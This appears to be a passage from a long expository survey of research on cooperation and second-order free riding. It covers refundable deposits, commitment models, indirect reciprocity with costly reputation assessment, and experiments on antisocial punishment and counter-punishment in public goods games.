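Willingness to punish is harder to prove than a contribution, which may come with a receipt. Anyone can claim that they would punish, so the most convincing test would be a staged offence, much as a shop might send in a pretend thief to see whether the guards react. If one in 100 encounters were staged and a committer had to pay a fee of 1 each time, the fees would average 0.01 a round, compared with the 2 that each pool punisher pays. Somebody would also have to pay for staging the offences and recording the responses, which would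 bring back some of the running costs that the system was meant to avoid.

### The holder of the deposits

Both models assume an honest holder who knows what everybody has done. The holder of a deposit on contributing needs to know who contributed. The holder of a punitive deposit also needs to know who met an offender and whether they imposed the fine. Sasaki and colleagues assume that everyone knows this, for instance through reputation, and leave out the cost of finding out.

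Whoever holds the deposits gains by finding fault if they can keep what is forfeited. Gerber and Wichardt suggest an independent body as the holder, such as the World Bank, which already has a reputation to protect. A village or club without such a body has to trust one of its own members. The leaders in Ozono and colleagues' experiment faced the same temptations as that member would, since they could keep any support they did not spend on fines. Matsushima (2023), in *Free-Rider Problem and Commitment*, relies instead on a social network that connects people's trust in those close to them. In that model, cooperation can last even if a fair number of people refuse to take part.

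Holding deposits also costs money, and payers can't use their deposits in the meantime. If these costs come to 5 percent of a deposit of 4, each committer pays 0.2 a round. That is still far below the cost of the fund, but the fine for not committing now has to exceed 0.2 to keep out people who make no deposit. Making the deposit larger to discourage fakers also raises this minimum.

### Experiments with deposits for contributing

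In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested a mechanism much like Gerber and Wichardt's. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, and then how much to contribute. Members who contributed as agreed got their deposits back. If too few people joined, everyone who had paid got their money back and the group played an ordinary public goods game.

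When the agreement required every player to join, groups came close to the highest possible earnings. When it required only some of them, deposits helped much less and were sometimes disruptive. Both results fit the four-player example, where everyone prefers to be the one who stays out once three are enough. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that fining people who do not join could complement a unanimity rule.

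*Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) reports a later experiment in which deposits stayed highly effective when players were uncertain how much the public good would be worth. Deposits also helped when they were too small to deter anyone from breaking the agreement. Cherry and McEvoy conclude that deposits help people coordinate, because paying one shows an intention to cooperate and others may follow for that reason alone.

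That finding is encouraging for agreements between governments, which might refuse to hand over large sums. But it also makes the evidence for the theory less clear, because deposits may succeed partly for reasons other than the fear of losing them. If they succeed mainly because people want to cooperate once they know that others will, deposits would do less to make those people punish, since they may never be willing to bear the cost of punishing.

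Shichijo, Akai and colleagues (2008), in *Designing a mechanism to cope with coordination failure*, used a refundable payment for goods that are more useful when other people have them too, such as a fuel-cell car that needs filling stations. In each session, 24 students at Osaka University played nine rounds in pairs, never meeting the same partner twice. Students who valued the good highly gained 150 yen if both partners bought it and lost 300 if they alone did. Students who valued it less lost money by buying it, whatever their partner did. Nobody knew which kind their partner was.

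In some sessions, students could first buy a reservation ticket for 50 yen. If only one partner bought a ticket, that student got the money back and the pair did not go on to the sale. If both bought one, each could buy the good, and anyone who did so immediately got the 50 yen back. A student who valued the good less had no reason to buy a ticket, because the best result was to get the money back. A free ticket would not have separated these students from those who valued the good more, since anyone could have taken one without meaning to buy.

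Total earnings were significantly higher with the tickets, both when two thirds of the students valued the good highly and when only one third did. With tickets, more than 80 percent of each kind of student behaved from the start as the theory predicted.

Unlike players in a public goods game, these students could not free ride on each other's purchases, because someone who did not buy the good got no benefit from it. The experiment shows that people readily understand a refundable payment and use it to find out who is serious. Shichijo and colleagues note that they tested only pairs, while a real product needs many buyers.

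### Later models of joining and keeping a promise

Theorists have since studied voluntary agreements. Wang and Chen (2019), in *The evolution of cooperation in public good game with deposit*, modelled a public goods game with defectors, ordinary contributors, and contributors who also make a deposit. Defectors and depositing contributors could coexist stably in this model, so deposits did not necessarily eliminate defection.

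Flores and Han (2024), in *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, examined how many members of a group should have to commit to an agreement to cooperate before it takes effect. Players on a square grid of 10,000 play in groups of five, and can behave differently depending on whether the agreement takes effect. An institution then fines players who committed but defected, or rewards those who kept their commitment.

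Strong fines produced the most cooperation when the agreement needed four or five members, because an agreement can punish only people who have joined it. If few members are enough, defectors do better by staying out and avoiding the fine. If nearly everybody has to join, the defectors who survive are those who join and cheat, and they pay the fine. This agrees with Cherry and McEvoy's finding that partial agreements do much worse. With weak fines, agreements needing an intermediate number of members could sustain some cooperation at lower multipliers. With rewards instead of fines, cooperation was common regardless of how many members were required.

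Han's 2021 model also compares rewards with fines. The institution has a fixed budget per person, and two players who both join an agreement share the cost of setting it up. Given a large enough budget, rewarding players who kept their word produced more cooperation than fining those who broke it. The payoffs suggest that this is because rewards also make joining more attractive. If cooperating costs 1, a reward of 1.5 for keeping a promise and a fine of 1.5 for breaking it give the same incentive to cooperate, but two players who both keep their promise each receive 1.5 under rewards and nothing under fines. Using part of the budget to reward people simply for joining raised cooperation further, whether the rest went to rewards or fines.

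Apart from the shared cost of the agreement, the money for these incentives comes from outside the game. Somebody would have to raise it, and that person would face second-order free riding. A deposit has the advantage that the offender has already supplied the money for the punishment.

When people can leave, it matters whether leaving counts as keeping a promise. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, let players leave the game for a safe payoff even after committing. This made players more willing to commit, but once commitment had even a small cost, hardly anyone cooperated and many left instead. Song and Han then compared a strict rule, which rewarded committed players only if they cooperated, with a flexible rule that also rewarded those who left, on the grounds that they had not defected.

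The strict rule produced more cooperation. Under the flexible rule, people could commit, leave, and collect both the reward and the safe payoff. But the flexible rule sometimes led to higher total earnings when the safe payoff was high and the institution had little money for rewards.

Punitive deposits have a similar loophole. The holder returns the deposit to everyone who has not failed to punish, including people who have never had occasion to. Refunding only people who have punished somebody is not a solution, because everyone in a group with no offenders would lose their deposit.

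Like *Commitment to Cooperation and Peer Punishment*, *Emergence of Social Punishment and Cooperation through Prior Commitments* combines promises with punishment. In its model, players can arrange agreements under which anyone who breaks their word must compensate the others. These agreements alone produce a fair amount of cooperation, but adding punishment raises it significantly, and punishers come to dominate. Sasaki and colleagues point out that such agreements have a cost that nobody gets back, so in that respect they resemble a punishment fund more than a deposit.

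### Has anyone tested a deposit for punishing?

None of the laboratory experiments described above required people to punish others to get their deposits back. The players in Cherry and McEvoy's experiments and the students in Osaka only had to contribute or buy. The evidence therefore supports Gerber and Wichardt's mechanism much more than the model by Sasaki and colleagues.

The experiment closest to punitive deposits involved a promise to accept punishment. In *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023), players could see how much their group produced but had only unreliable information about each member's contribution. They could commit to having the whole group punished if cooperation fell below a target. Cooperation was higher than in groups without punishment and in groups that punished individuals. Players will evidently commit in advance to a penalty, but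 this penalty fell on the whole group, and no member had to pay a fee and confront an offender.

A direct test would need many rounds, because deposits are weakest after a long quiet period. Groups could make deposits and cooperate until offences had become rare. The experimenters could then introduce a player who defects and see how many committers paid the fee to punish. To find out whether the deposit caused the punishment, the experimenters could require players in some groups to punish defectors to get their deposits back, and players in other groups only to contribute.

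## Who pays for judging other people's reputations?

Punitive deposits work only if people know who has cooperated and who has punished, which they might learn through reputation. Reputation can also replace fines through indirect reciprocity, in which people help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one. People who refuse keep what they would have given, so punishing this way seems to require no sacrifice that second-order free riders could avoid.

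Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that reputation can sustain cooperation even if the same two people never meet again. In such models, players meet at random, and a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. The recipient can't return the favour, but others who hear about it can. Players who help only recipients with a good reputation are called discriminators.

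### When refusing help looks like defection

Image scoring, the simplest rule for judging people, gives a good reputation to anyone who helps and a bad one to anyone who refuses. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, explains why this rule fails. Discriminators, who help only people with good reputations, get a bad reputation when they refuse to help a defector, and other discriminators may then refuse to help them. If a helper gives up 1 and the recipient gains 3, the refusal saves 1 but may lose 3. Helping everyone and leaving others to turn defectors away is safer, and it is another form of second-order free riding.

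Mistakes make this worse. A discriminator who accidentally fails to help gets a bad reputation, the next discriminator refuses to help that person and gets one too, and so on. In a population of only discriminators, everyone eventually has a bad reputation.

The usual solution is to consider the recipient's reputation as well. Two rules that do this are simple standing, which Sigmund calls MILD, and stern judging, or STERN.

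| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good |

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 256 possible rules and found only eight that could sustain cooperation once everyone had adopted them. All eight let a person with a good reputation refuse to help someone with a bad one. A judge applying these rules has to know the recipient's reputation as well as what the donor did.

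### Refusing help to people who did not contribute

In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) used reputation to support a collective task. Members of a group of *n* people first have one chance to contribute to the task. Contributing costs *C* and benefits only the other members. They then play a helping game. In each period, one randomly chosen member needs help, and each of the others can pay *c* to give that person *b*. After each period, the game continues with probability *w*.

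Everyone starts in good standing. People who do not contribute to the collective task lose their good standing permanently. Contributors lose it if they fail to help someone in good standing, but can regain it by helping somebody later.

Players called Shunners contribute to the task and then help only people in good standing. Cooperators contribute and help everybody, and defectors do neither. An attempt to help fails by accident with probability *e*. A population of Shunners can keep out defectors if

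((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (*b* − *c*)(1 − *e*)(1 − *we*)/(1 − *w*) > *C*.

The left side is what a Shunner earns from the helping game. Each period is worth (*b* − *c*)(*n* − 1)/*n* on average, and the game lasts 1/(1 − *w*) periods. The factors containing *e* account for help that fails and for help that Shunners refuse to people who recently failed to help.

In Panchanathan and Boyd's illustration, 100 people play an average of 20 periods, helping costs 1 and gives the recipient 2, and 5 percent of attempts to help fail. A defector saves the 5 it costs to contribute to the collective task but loses the roughly 17.9 that a Shunner earns from the helping game.

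Shunners also do better than Cooperators, who pay to help people in bad standing and gain nothing by it. Under peer punishment, punishing a mistake costs the punisher a fee, but shunning saves the Shunner the cost of helping, so mistakes strengthen this kind of punishment. The group still loses, because the shunned person goes without help worth more than it would have cost.

The condition does not depend on what the collective task achieves, so Shunners, like Boyd and Richerson's moralists, can sustain a useless or harmful custom as easily as a good one.

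Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who contribute to the collective task but help nobody afterwards. In Fowler's simplified version, cooperation breaks down when such players appear. But they would do badly under the original rules, because they would lose their good standing by refusing to help someone who has it. With the values in the illustration, they would contribute 5 to the collective task and then receive help worth only about 2.

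It is harder to explain how Shunners become common in the first place. Panchanathan and Boyd thought people would probably start helping one another before they made help depend on contributing to a collective task. A lone Shunner among such people refuses to help them because they have not contributed, and they respond by refusing to help the Shunner. If every attempt to help succeeds, the others each earn about 20 from the helping game, while the Shunner receives help worth about 2 in the first period only and also spends 5 on the task. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that chance or competition between groups could make Shunners common.

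### Nobody has a reason to report

Panchanathan and Boyd assume that everyone in the group knows what everyone else has done. For this to be true, somebody has to watch, judge and spread the news, which takes effort and benefits everybody. Suzuki and Kimura (2013), in *Indirect reciprocity is sensitive to costs of information transfer*, added this assessment cost to a model of indirect reciprocity. Players in a very large population meet in random pairs. Each player's conduct is seen by an observer, who decides whether to pay *k* to update that player's reputation. An observer who does so with probability *q* earns, on average,

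payoff from the game − *kq*.

The payoff from the game depends on how players treat others and on their own reputation, but not on *q*. Someone who never reports therefore receives as much help as someone who always reports, and avoids the cost of reporting. This is true however small the cost and whichever rule people use to judge one another. Under natural selection, people stop reporting, reputations disappear and defectors take over.

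Suzuki and Kimura simulated 200 players with reputation scores from −5 to 5. When reporting was free, cooperation became common if helpers gave up little relative to what recipients gained. When reporting reduced the reporter's payoff by just 1 percent of the benefit of being helped, cooperation failed under image scoring, simple standing and stern judging. It also failed when the recipient, rather than an observer, had to report.

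Suzuki and Kimura then let a second observer lower the reputation of a first observer who had not reported. This worked only if the second observer's reports were free. Otherwise, players left this job to others too, which is the same regress that undermines second-order punishment.

The result depends on people being able to use reputations without contributing to them, and on each report making no difference to the person who files it. Suzuki and Kimura suggest that people who report might survive if they lived in the same groups or neighbourhoods, where they would benefit from one another's reports. In a small enough community, people can also see for themselves how others behave.

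Reputations also have to be kept up to date. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) models reputations that fade until nobody knows whether a person is good or bad. Fading makes free riders harder to identify and cooperation much harder to maintain.

### Paying for judgement in advance

In *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016) borrowed the idea of advance payment from pool punishment, where it shows who has not paid. In each round, players can first pay *k* towards a shared assessment system. They then play the helping game, in which an attempt to help fails with probability *e*.

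The system gives everyone two labels. "Good" or "bad" describes how a person has behaved in the helping game, and "nice" or "nasty" describes whether they have paid for judging reputations. Discriminators help only people who are both good and nice. Some discriminators pay and others evade payment. Cooperators help everybody, defectors help nobody, and neither group pays.

Without the second label, evading discriminators get as much help as paying ones and save *k*. Payers then disappear, and the assessment system collapses.

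With the second label, people who do not pay receive no help from discriminators. To find out when this is enough to make everyone pay, suppose that all players are paying discriminators and let *g* be the share with a good label. Under both simple standing and stern judging, a player earns a good label by successfully helping a good recipient or by refusing a bad one. The first happens with probability (1 − *e*)*g* and the second with probability 1 − *g*. The share of good labels is therefore stable when

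*g* = (1 − *e*)*g* + (1 − *g*),

which gives *g* = 1/(1 + *e*). A paying discriminator receives *b* with probability (1 − *e*)*g* and spends *c* with the same probability, so the average payoff is (*b* − *c*)(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*) − *k*. A single defector in this population receives no help, spends nothing and earns 0. Defectors therefore cannot spread if

(*b* − *c*)(1 − *e*)/(1 + *e*) > *k*.

The condition is the same for both rules because they disagree only about helping a bad recipient, which discriminators never do.

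Sasaki and colleagues illustrate the model with a benefit of 1.5, a cost of 1, a 1 percent chance that help fails and an assessment cost of 0.3. These values make the left side about 0.49, so paying is stable. The table shows what each kind of player earns per round when almost everyone else is a paying discriminator.

| Player | Help received | Cost of helping | Assessment cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
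| Paying discriminator | 1.47 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evading discriminator | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.98 |
| Cooperator | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.99 |

About 61.5 percent of possible starting mixtures lead to a population in which everybody pays. Many of these mixtures include evading discriminators, who help payers spread by refusing to help anyone else. With the payoffs in the example, a few payers can spread among defectors and evading discriminators if evading discriminators make up more than about 20 percent of the population. If everyone else is a defector, payers need to make up about 61 percent of the population to spread. The model makes it easier for payers to spread by assuming that labels stay accurate however few people pay for them.

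A single payment covers both judgements, as in a punishment fund that also fines non-payers, and this stops the regress. But a fund has to spend money to fine people, whereas a discriminator saves 1 by refusing to help a non-payer.

### Players who pay but still help non-payers

Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge a remaining gap. Some players might pay and refuse to help bad people but still help good people who have not paid. Sasaki and colleagues call these players non-linking discriminators because they do not link help to payment. When everybody pays, there are no bad people to refuse, so non-linking discriminators earn the same as the others and can become common through neutral drift.

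Evading the payment for judging reputations becomes worthwhile once few people refuse to help non-payers. In the example, a good reputation brings in help worth 1.47 a round. A discriminator who evades the payment but still behaves well loses only the share of this help that would have come from people who refuse to help non-payers. Evading saves 0.3, so it is worthwhile once those people make up less than about 20 percent of the population.

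In a population of 100 with one non-linking discriminator, drift has about a one in 80 chance of reducing the other discriminators to 20 before the non-linking ones disappear. Peer punishers and honest committers face about the same risk.

Mistakes may again protect the system. If one person in 100 gets a bad label by accident, a non-linking discriminator spends about 0.01 a round on helping such people, while the other discriminators spend nothing on them and so gain a small advantage. Sasaki and colleagues report preliminary results in which errors at the payment stage favour paying discriminators over non-linking ones.

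### Is it better to fine people or to refuse them help?

People who know others' reputations could also use them to decide whom to fine. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) compared this with refusing help. Donors could help, refuse or pay a fee to fine the recipient. They tested nine strategies under each of 64 rules for judging people and found that only two of the strategies could sustain cooperation. Both help people with a good reputation, but one refuses to help people with a bad reputation and the other fines them.

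The outcome depends on how accurate reputations are. If a player receives the wrong reputation with probability *μ*, the accuracy is *q* = 1 − 2*μ*. It is 1 when there are no mistakes and 0 when reputations are random. Behaving well raises the chance of a good reputation by *q*. If people refuse help to those with a bad reputation, a good one is worth *b*, so cooperation is stable when

*qb* > *c*.

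If people instead fine those with a bad reputation, a good one is worth *b* plus the fine. Fines can therefore sustain cooperation when reputations are less accurate, provided that

*q*(*b* + fine) > *c* and *q*(*b* + fine) > fee.

The disadvantage is that people who have done nothing wrong sometimes get a bad reputation and a fine. Each fine costs the group both the fee and the fine, while refusing help costs it only the benefit it would have gained. The average payoff in a population that uses fines is

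(1 − *μ*)(*b* − *c*) − *μ*(fee + fine).

Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example in which help costs 1 and is worth 2, the fee is 0.5 and the fine is 2. When accuracy is just above one half, about a quarter of reputations are wrong, and a population that refuses help earns about 0.75 per person. When accuracy is just below one half, refusing help no longer sustains cooperation, and a population that uses fines earns about 0.125 per person. When accuracy is below 3/7, fines leave people worse off than if everyone defected. So fines are the best choice only when accuracy lies between 3/7 and 1/2. If the fine is 2.5 or more, fines are never the best choice.

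Whenever refusing help can sustain cooperation, it yields higher payoffs than fining. In simulations where people could move between a group that refused help and one that used fines, the more efficient group quickly won.

Ohtsuki and colleagues assume that information about reputations is free. In their example, if it cost each person more than 0.125 a round, fines would never be the best choice, because people would do better to defect and save the money.

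### Paying judges through fees

People also have to agree on who is good and who is bad. Sigmund describes simulations in which each player keeps their own list of reputations and sees only some of what the others do. Stern judging fails completely, because two players who disagree about a recipient also disagree about anyone who helps that recipient. Eventually, each player regards a random half of the others as bad. Simple standing does much better, and by Sigmund's approximate formula, players regard about 91 percent of the others as good if 1 percent of attempts to help fail.

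A shared source of judgements solves this problem, but somebody has to pay for it. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (Nakamura and Dieckmann, 2016) models two competing monitors who sell information about reputations, somewhat like credit agencies. The monitors pay to observe people's conduct and make up reputations for those they have not observed. Discriminators pay a fee for this information and show which monitor they prefer, and the less popular monitor copies the other.

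Competition made the monitors reliable, as long as they adapted faster than the players changed strategy. In one set of simulations, a player who received help gained ten times what the helper gave up, and the monitors initially observed nobody. Under both simple standing and stern judging, cooperation took hold when half the players started as discriminators and the rest as defectors, but failed when only 30 percent started as discriminators. Under image scoring, cooperation failed even when everyone started as a discriminator.

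Cooperation got started more easily under stern judging than under simple standing, but stern judging led to less cooperation and required more monitoring, since monitors had to observe almost everything.

Fees work here because players who do not pay cannot see reputations, so they have to help everyone or nobody. In Suzuki and Kimura's model, people who never report can still use other people's reports. In reality, information is easy to copy. If clients passed it on to friends, those friends could become free riders, a possibility the fee model does not include.

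When it is costly to learn individuals' reputations, people may judge others by the reputation of their group instead. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) models this. As the cost of looking up individual reputations rose, the basin of attraction shrank for discriminators who looked them up and grew for defectors. When people judge by group, good behaviour hardly improves a person's own reputation, so people have little reason to cooperate.

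### Paying judges through taxes

Sasaki and colleagues' assessment system resembles a tax, since people who do not pay lose access to help. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) examines how large such a tax could be and how to stop people from evading it. In the model, an institution of one or more judges uses stern judging and announces everybody's reputation. Without the institution, people would rely on private opinions, and cooperation would collapse.

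The largest tax people would rationally pay is everything they gain from having the institution. With a single judge who makes mistakes with probability *u*, this comes to

(*b* − *c*)(1 − *u*)

per round. If the benefit of help is 1.5, its cost is 1 and the judge is wrong 1 percent of the time, the maximum is 0.495.

People would be willing to pay this much if everyone did, but each may still try to avoid paying. The institution therefore audits people at random and gives anyone it catches evading the tax a bad reputation. Discriminators then refuse to help the evader, so punishing costs them nothing. Kessinger and Plotkin show that discriminators who evade the tax cannot spread if the chance of an audit is higher than the tax divided by its maximum.

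That rule sets the audit chance much higher than necessary. A tax of 0.3 is 61 percent of the maximum in the example, so an audit chance above 61 percent would certainly be enough. But a discriminator who evades the tax saves only 0.3 and, if caught, loses help worth about 1.49, so catching just over one evader in five would make evasion a bad choice.

Defectors who also evade the tax are a greater threat when judges often make mistakes, because some of these defectors are mistakenly given a good reputation. If a single judge is wrong 10 percent of the time and there are no audits, cooperation can't survive a tax above 80 percent of the maximum, no matter how valuable help is.

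A judge might also sell good reputations. In Kessinger and Plotkin's model, judges who are caught taking a bribe lose their job and that round's salary, so they accept a bribe only if it exceeds the salary multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A better-paid judge is therefore more expensive to bribe.

For a defector who bribes the judge in every round, Kessinger and Plotkin find that cooperation can be stable only if

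*Nβ* > 1 + *u*/(*r*(1 − *u*)),

where *N* is the population, *β* the chance that an audit catches a corrupt judge, and *r* the tax as a share of its maximum. In a population of 1,000 with a judge who is wrong 5 percent of the time, *β* must be at least 0.15 percent per round if the tax is 10 percent of the maximum. If the tax is only 1 percent, it must be at least 0.63 percent, because the judge's salary is lower and a bribe costs less.

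Corrupt judges would undermine cooperation, which depends on reliable reputations. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (2016) finds that deceptive strategies make people's views of one another less consistent and destroy cooperation under every rule it tests, though cooperation lasts longer under some rules than others.

Kessinger and Plotkin's institution spends all its tax revenue on the judges' salaries, so the model does not explain who pays for auditing the judges. Kessinger and Plotkin also assume that the institution already exists, and leave the question of how one forms to political science. They add that small communities may need such an institution less, because gossip can be enough for people to agree about reputations.

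### Will people pay to share what they know?

In *Information exchange in laboratory markets*, Hoffmann, Kittel and Larsen (2020) tested whether people in Vienna would pay to report on others. Their 180 participants played in groups of three investors and six recipients for at least 24 rounds. In each round, an investor could send up to ten tokens to a recipient. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the recipient decided how much to return. In half of the groups, investors could then tell one another what the recipient had done, at a cost that varied randomly from 0 to 1 token.

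Investors usually shared information when doing so was free, but when it cost one token, worth about €0.10, they did so in only 8.9 percent of cases. Other experiments have found similarly sharp declines.

Competition also discouraged investors from sharing information. In some groups, the investors who earned the most received bonuses of €10 and €5, so helping another investor avoid a dishonest recipient could hurt an investor's own chance of a bonus. Investors in these groups were about 20 percentage points less likely to share. Recipients returned more when investors could share information, but this gain disappeared when investors were competing.

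Investors were not purely self-interested, however, and still occasionally shared information when it cost one token. They used information mainly to punish. They were about 15 percentage points more likely to report a recipient who had returned less than they sent, and less likely to report a generous one.

Investors also reciprocated. They were 34 percentage points more likely to share if the other investors had always shared than if they had never done so, and they stopped sharing with those who refused. Withholding information from people who do not supply any works much like refusing to help people with a nasty label, and also saves money. Reciprocating was probably easier in these groups because there were only three investors, who could identify one another and met repeatedly.

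Reporting may be easier to sustain when it is visible. Nakamura and Dieckmann describe a model by Robert Gazzale in which sellers can see whether a buyer has reported on earlier sellers. Sellers fear a bad report, so they give better treatment to buyers who have reported before, which makes reporting worthwhile for the buyer.

### Will people pay to find out more?

Even when reports exist, using them can take effort. Simple standing and stern judging require people to know why somebody refused to help, which may take extra work to find out. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, review experiments on whether people make this effort. In one, by Aljaž Ule and colleagues, donors could see for free whether a recipient had helped others and could pay a small amount to learn the reputations of the people involved. Among participants who helped selectively,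 about twice as many used only the free information as used both kinds.

Tateishi and Imada showed 604 participants in Japan descriptions of donors who had helped or refused recipients with good or bad reputations. The participants rated donors more harshly for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one, but they received the information about recipients' reputations for free. In an experiment by Violet Swakman and colleagues, people used such information mainly when the other person had refused to help, which is when it matters most.

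If most people don't look into why someone refused to help, refusing to help a defector can still damage a person's reputation, as under image scoring. Even so, some reputation systems work reasonably well without this information. Sigmund points to eBay, where buyers and sellers rated their trading partners, the ratings didn't take into account the rater's own reputation, and honesty was remarkably high.

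## What happens when punishment is aimed at cooperators?

In most models of punishment, contributors can fine defectors and people who don't do their share of the punishing, but nobody can fine a player for cooperating. When experimenters lift this restriction, some people choose to fine cooperators. This antisocial punishment can cancel the benefit of allowing punishment.

### The same game in 16 cities

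*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports one experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together and played the 20-token public goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. A player could spend one token to fine another group member three tokens, and nobody learned who had fined them. The researchers called a fine antisocial if its target had contributed at least as much as the punisher.

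Students in every city fined people who contributed less than they did, and by fairly similar amounts. Antisocial punishment varied much more. It hardly occurred in some cities, while in others students fined equal or higher contributors as heavily as lower ones. The table gives average contributions in the four cities with the most antisocial punishment and the four with the least.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
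|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |

In five of the 16 cities, punishment made no significant difference to contributions. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions when punishment was possible (rank correlation −0.90).

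Low cooperation may partly cause antisocial punishment. In cities where students contributed little in the first round, before anyone had been fined, they spent more on antisocial punishment later. But among groups in the same city that started at the same level and fined low contributors equally, those with one more point of antisocial punishment on average contributed about 1.3 tokens less in later rounds. The definition of antisocial punishment is also broad enough to include a student who contributes nothing fining another who contributes nothing.

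Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. We can't establish why from one student group per city. If the pattern is general, peer punishment works worst where people most need a substitute for courts and police. The pattern also limits what we can learn from the experiments with punishment funds, because Zhang and colleagues worked in Vienna and Hilbe and colleagues in Kiel, and students in nearby Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen did little antisocial punishing.

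### Revenge

Much antisocial punishment is probably revenge. In most of the 16 cities, students who had been fined in one round punished contributors more in the next, although they could only guess who had fined them. Cinyabuguma and colleagues found signs of revenge in Fehr and Gächter's Zurich data too. A group's highest contributor received 32 percent of all punishment points in groups that stayed together, but 8.5 percent in groups that changed every round, where earlier punishers had usually moved to another group.

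In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), students learned who had fined them and could fine those people in return, which is called counter-punishment. They retaliated against 25 percent of fines in groups whose members changed and 30 percent in fixed groups.

That was enough to undermine punishment. Students fined one another less often than in Zurich, although there was more defection to punish. Only about 30 percent of those fined contributed more in the next round, compared with 89 percent in Zurich's fixed groups. In this study's fixed groups, contributions averaged 8.4 tokens over ten rounds but had fallen to 2.7 by the last. The published version of the study, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008), concludes that groups earned less than they would have without punishment.

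Revenge makes second-order free riding more attractive, because only people who punish risk it. Nikiforakis points out that revenge has no free-rider problem of its own. A fine for defecting benefits the whole group, but a person who strikes back does so for themselves. Punishment should therefore weaken more than revenge as groups get larger.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, compared the harm from revenge with the possible benefits of second-order punishment. In Rennes, 120 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Most could fine one another a second time within each round, and the experimenters varied what information they had when deciding whether to do so.

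| What players knew before fining again | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since they could fine only once | 15.5 |
| Who had fined the other players, but not who had fined them | 16.2 |
| Who had fined everyone, including them | 10.6 |
| Only who had fined them | 7.2 |
| Who had fined everyone, with five chances to fine | 9.9 |

Players who had fined others less than average in the first stage received more fines in the second, so there was some second-order punishment of the useful kind. It raised contributions from 15.5 to 16.2 at most, which could be chance, while revenge alone cut them by more than half. When players had five chances to fine, they earned less than the 20 tokens each would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished. Each version had only six groups, so the averages are rough.

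The second row is encouraging for punishment funds, because a fund also separates the fine from any one punisher. But the separation is incomplete, because a fund that fines non-payers has to make payments visible, so an offender can see who financed the fine. Offenders have the most trouble singling out a target for revenge when everybody has paid.

### Anger, talk and a second round of fines

Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, studied why players punish those who punished them. Some of their 336 students in York played alone and others in teams of three, who chatted for a minute before each decision. Two coders then classified the messages. Only emotional motives, such as anger at having been fined, significantly predicted counter-punishment.

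Players counter-punished even those who had fined below-average contributors. These punishers lost about 1.9 points to counter-punishment, compared with about 2.6 for those who had fined average or above-average contributors, a difference that could easily be chance. Punishment did not significantly raise contributions, whether individuals or teams made the decisions.

Retaliation does not always have this effect. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, players kept the same identification number throughout, so everyone could track what everyone else did. Cooperation was no lower than in earlier experiments without counter-punishment. Contributions and earnings depended on whether players could talk. Communication was also the most important feature in the large experiment by Alsobay and colleagues.

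Cinyabuguma and colleagues tested whether a second stage of fines would restrain the first. After every third round, 128 students at Brown University saw how much each person had spent on fining low, average and high contributors, and could then fine one another again. The main targets were people who had punished high contributors, and they cut back. By the last round, nobody fined their group's highest contributor. Spending on first-stage fines was 44 percent lower than in similar experiments without the second stage, and players earned about 13.3 experimental dollars per round out of a possible 16, compared with 12.5 and 12.9 in those experiments.

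The improvement was modest, and contributions did not rise significantly. Defectors used the second round of punishment mostly to retaliate against the people who had fined them, which discouraged useful punishment. They retaliated less after the last round of the game, when there was no future punishment to deter, so some of the revenge was calculated, even if much of it came from anger.

### Models that let everybody punish

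Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*, used the same kind of model as Hauert and colleagues, where people can stay out for a safe payoff, but removed the restriction on who can be punished. Each player contributes, defects or stays out, and can fine any combination of contributors, defectors and non-participants. This gives 24 strategies instead of the usual four.

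In calculations of long-run behaviour for 100,000 random sets of payoffs, players cooperated on average 34 percent of the time without punishment and 87 percent when only contributors could punish and only defectors could be fined. With all 24 strategies, cooperation fell back to 34 percent, and players fined contributors about as often as defectors.

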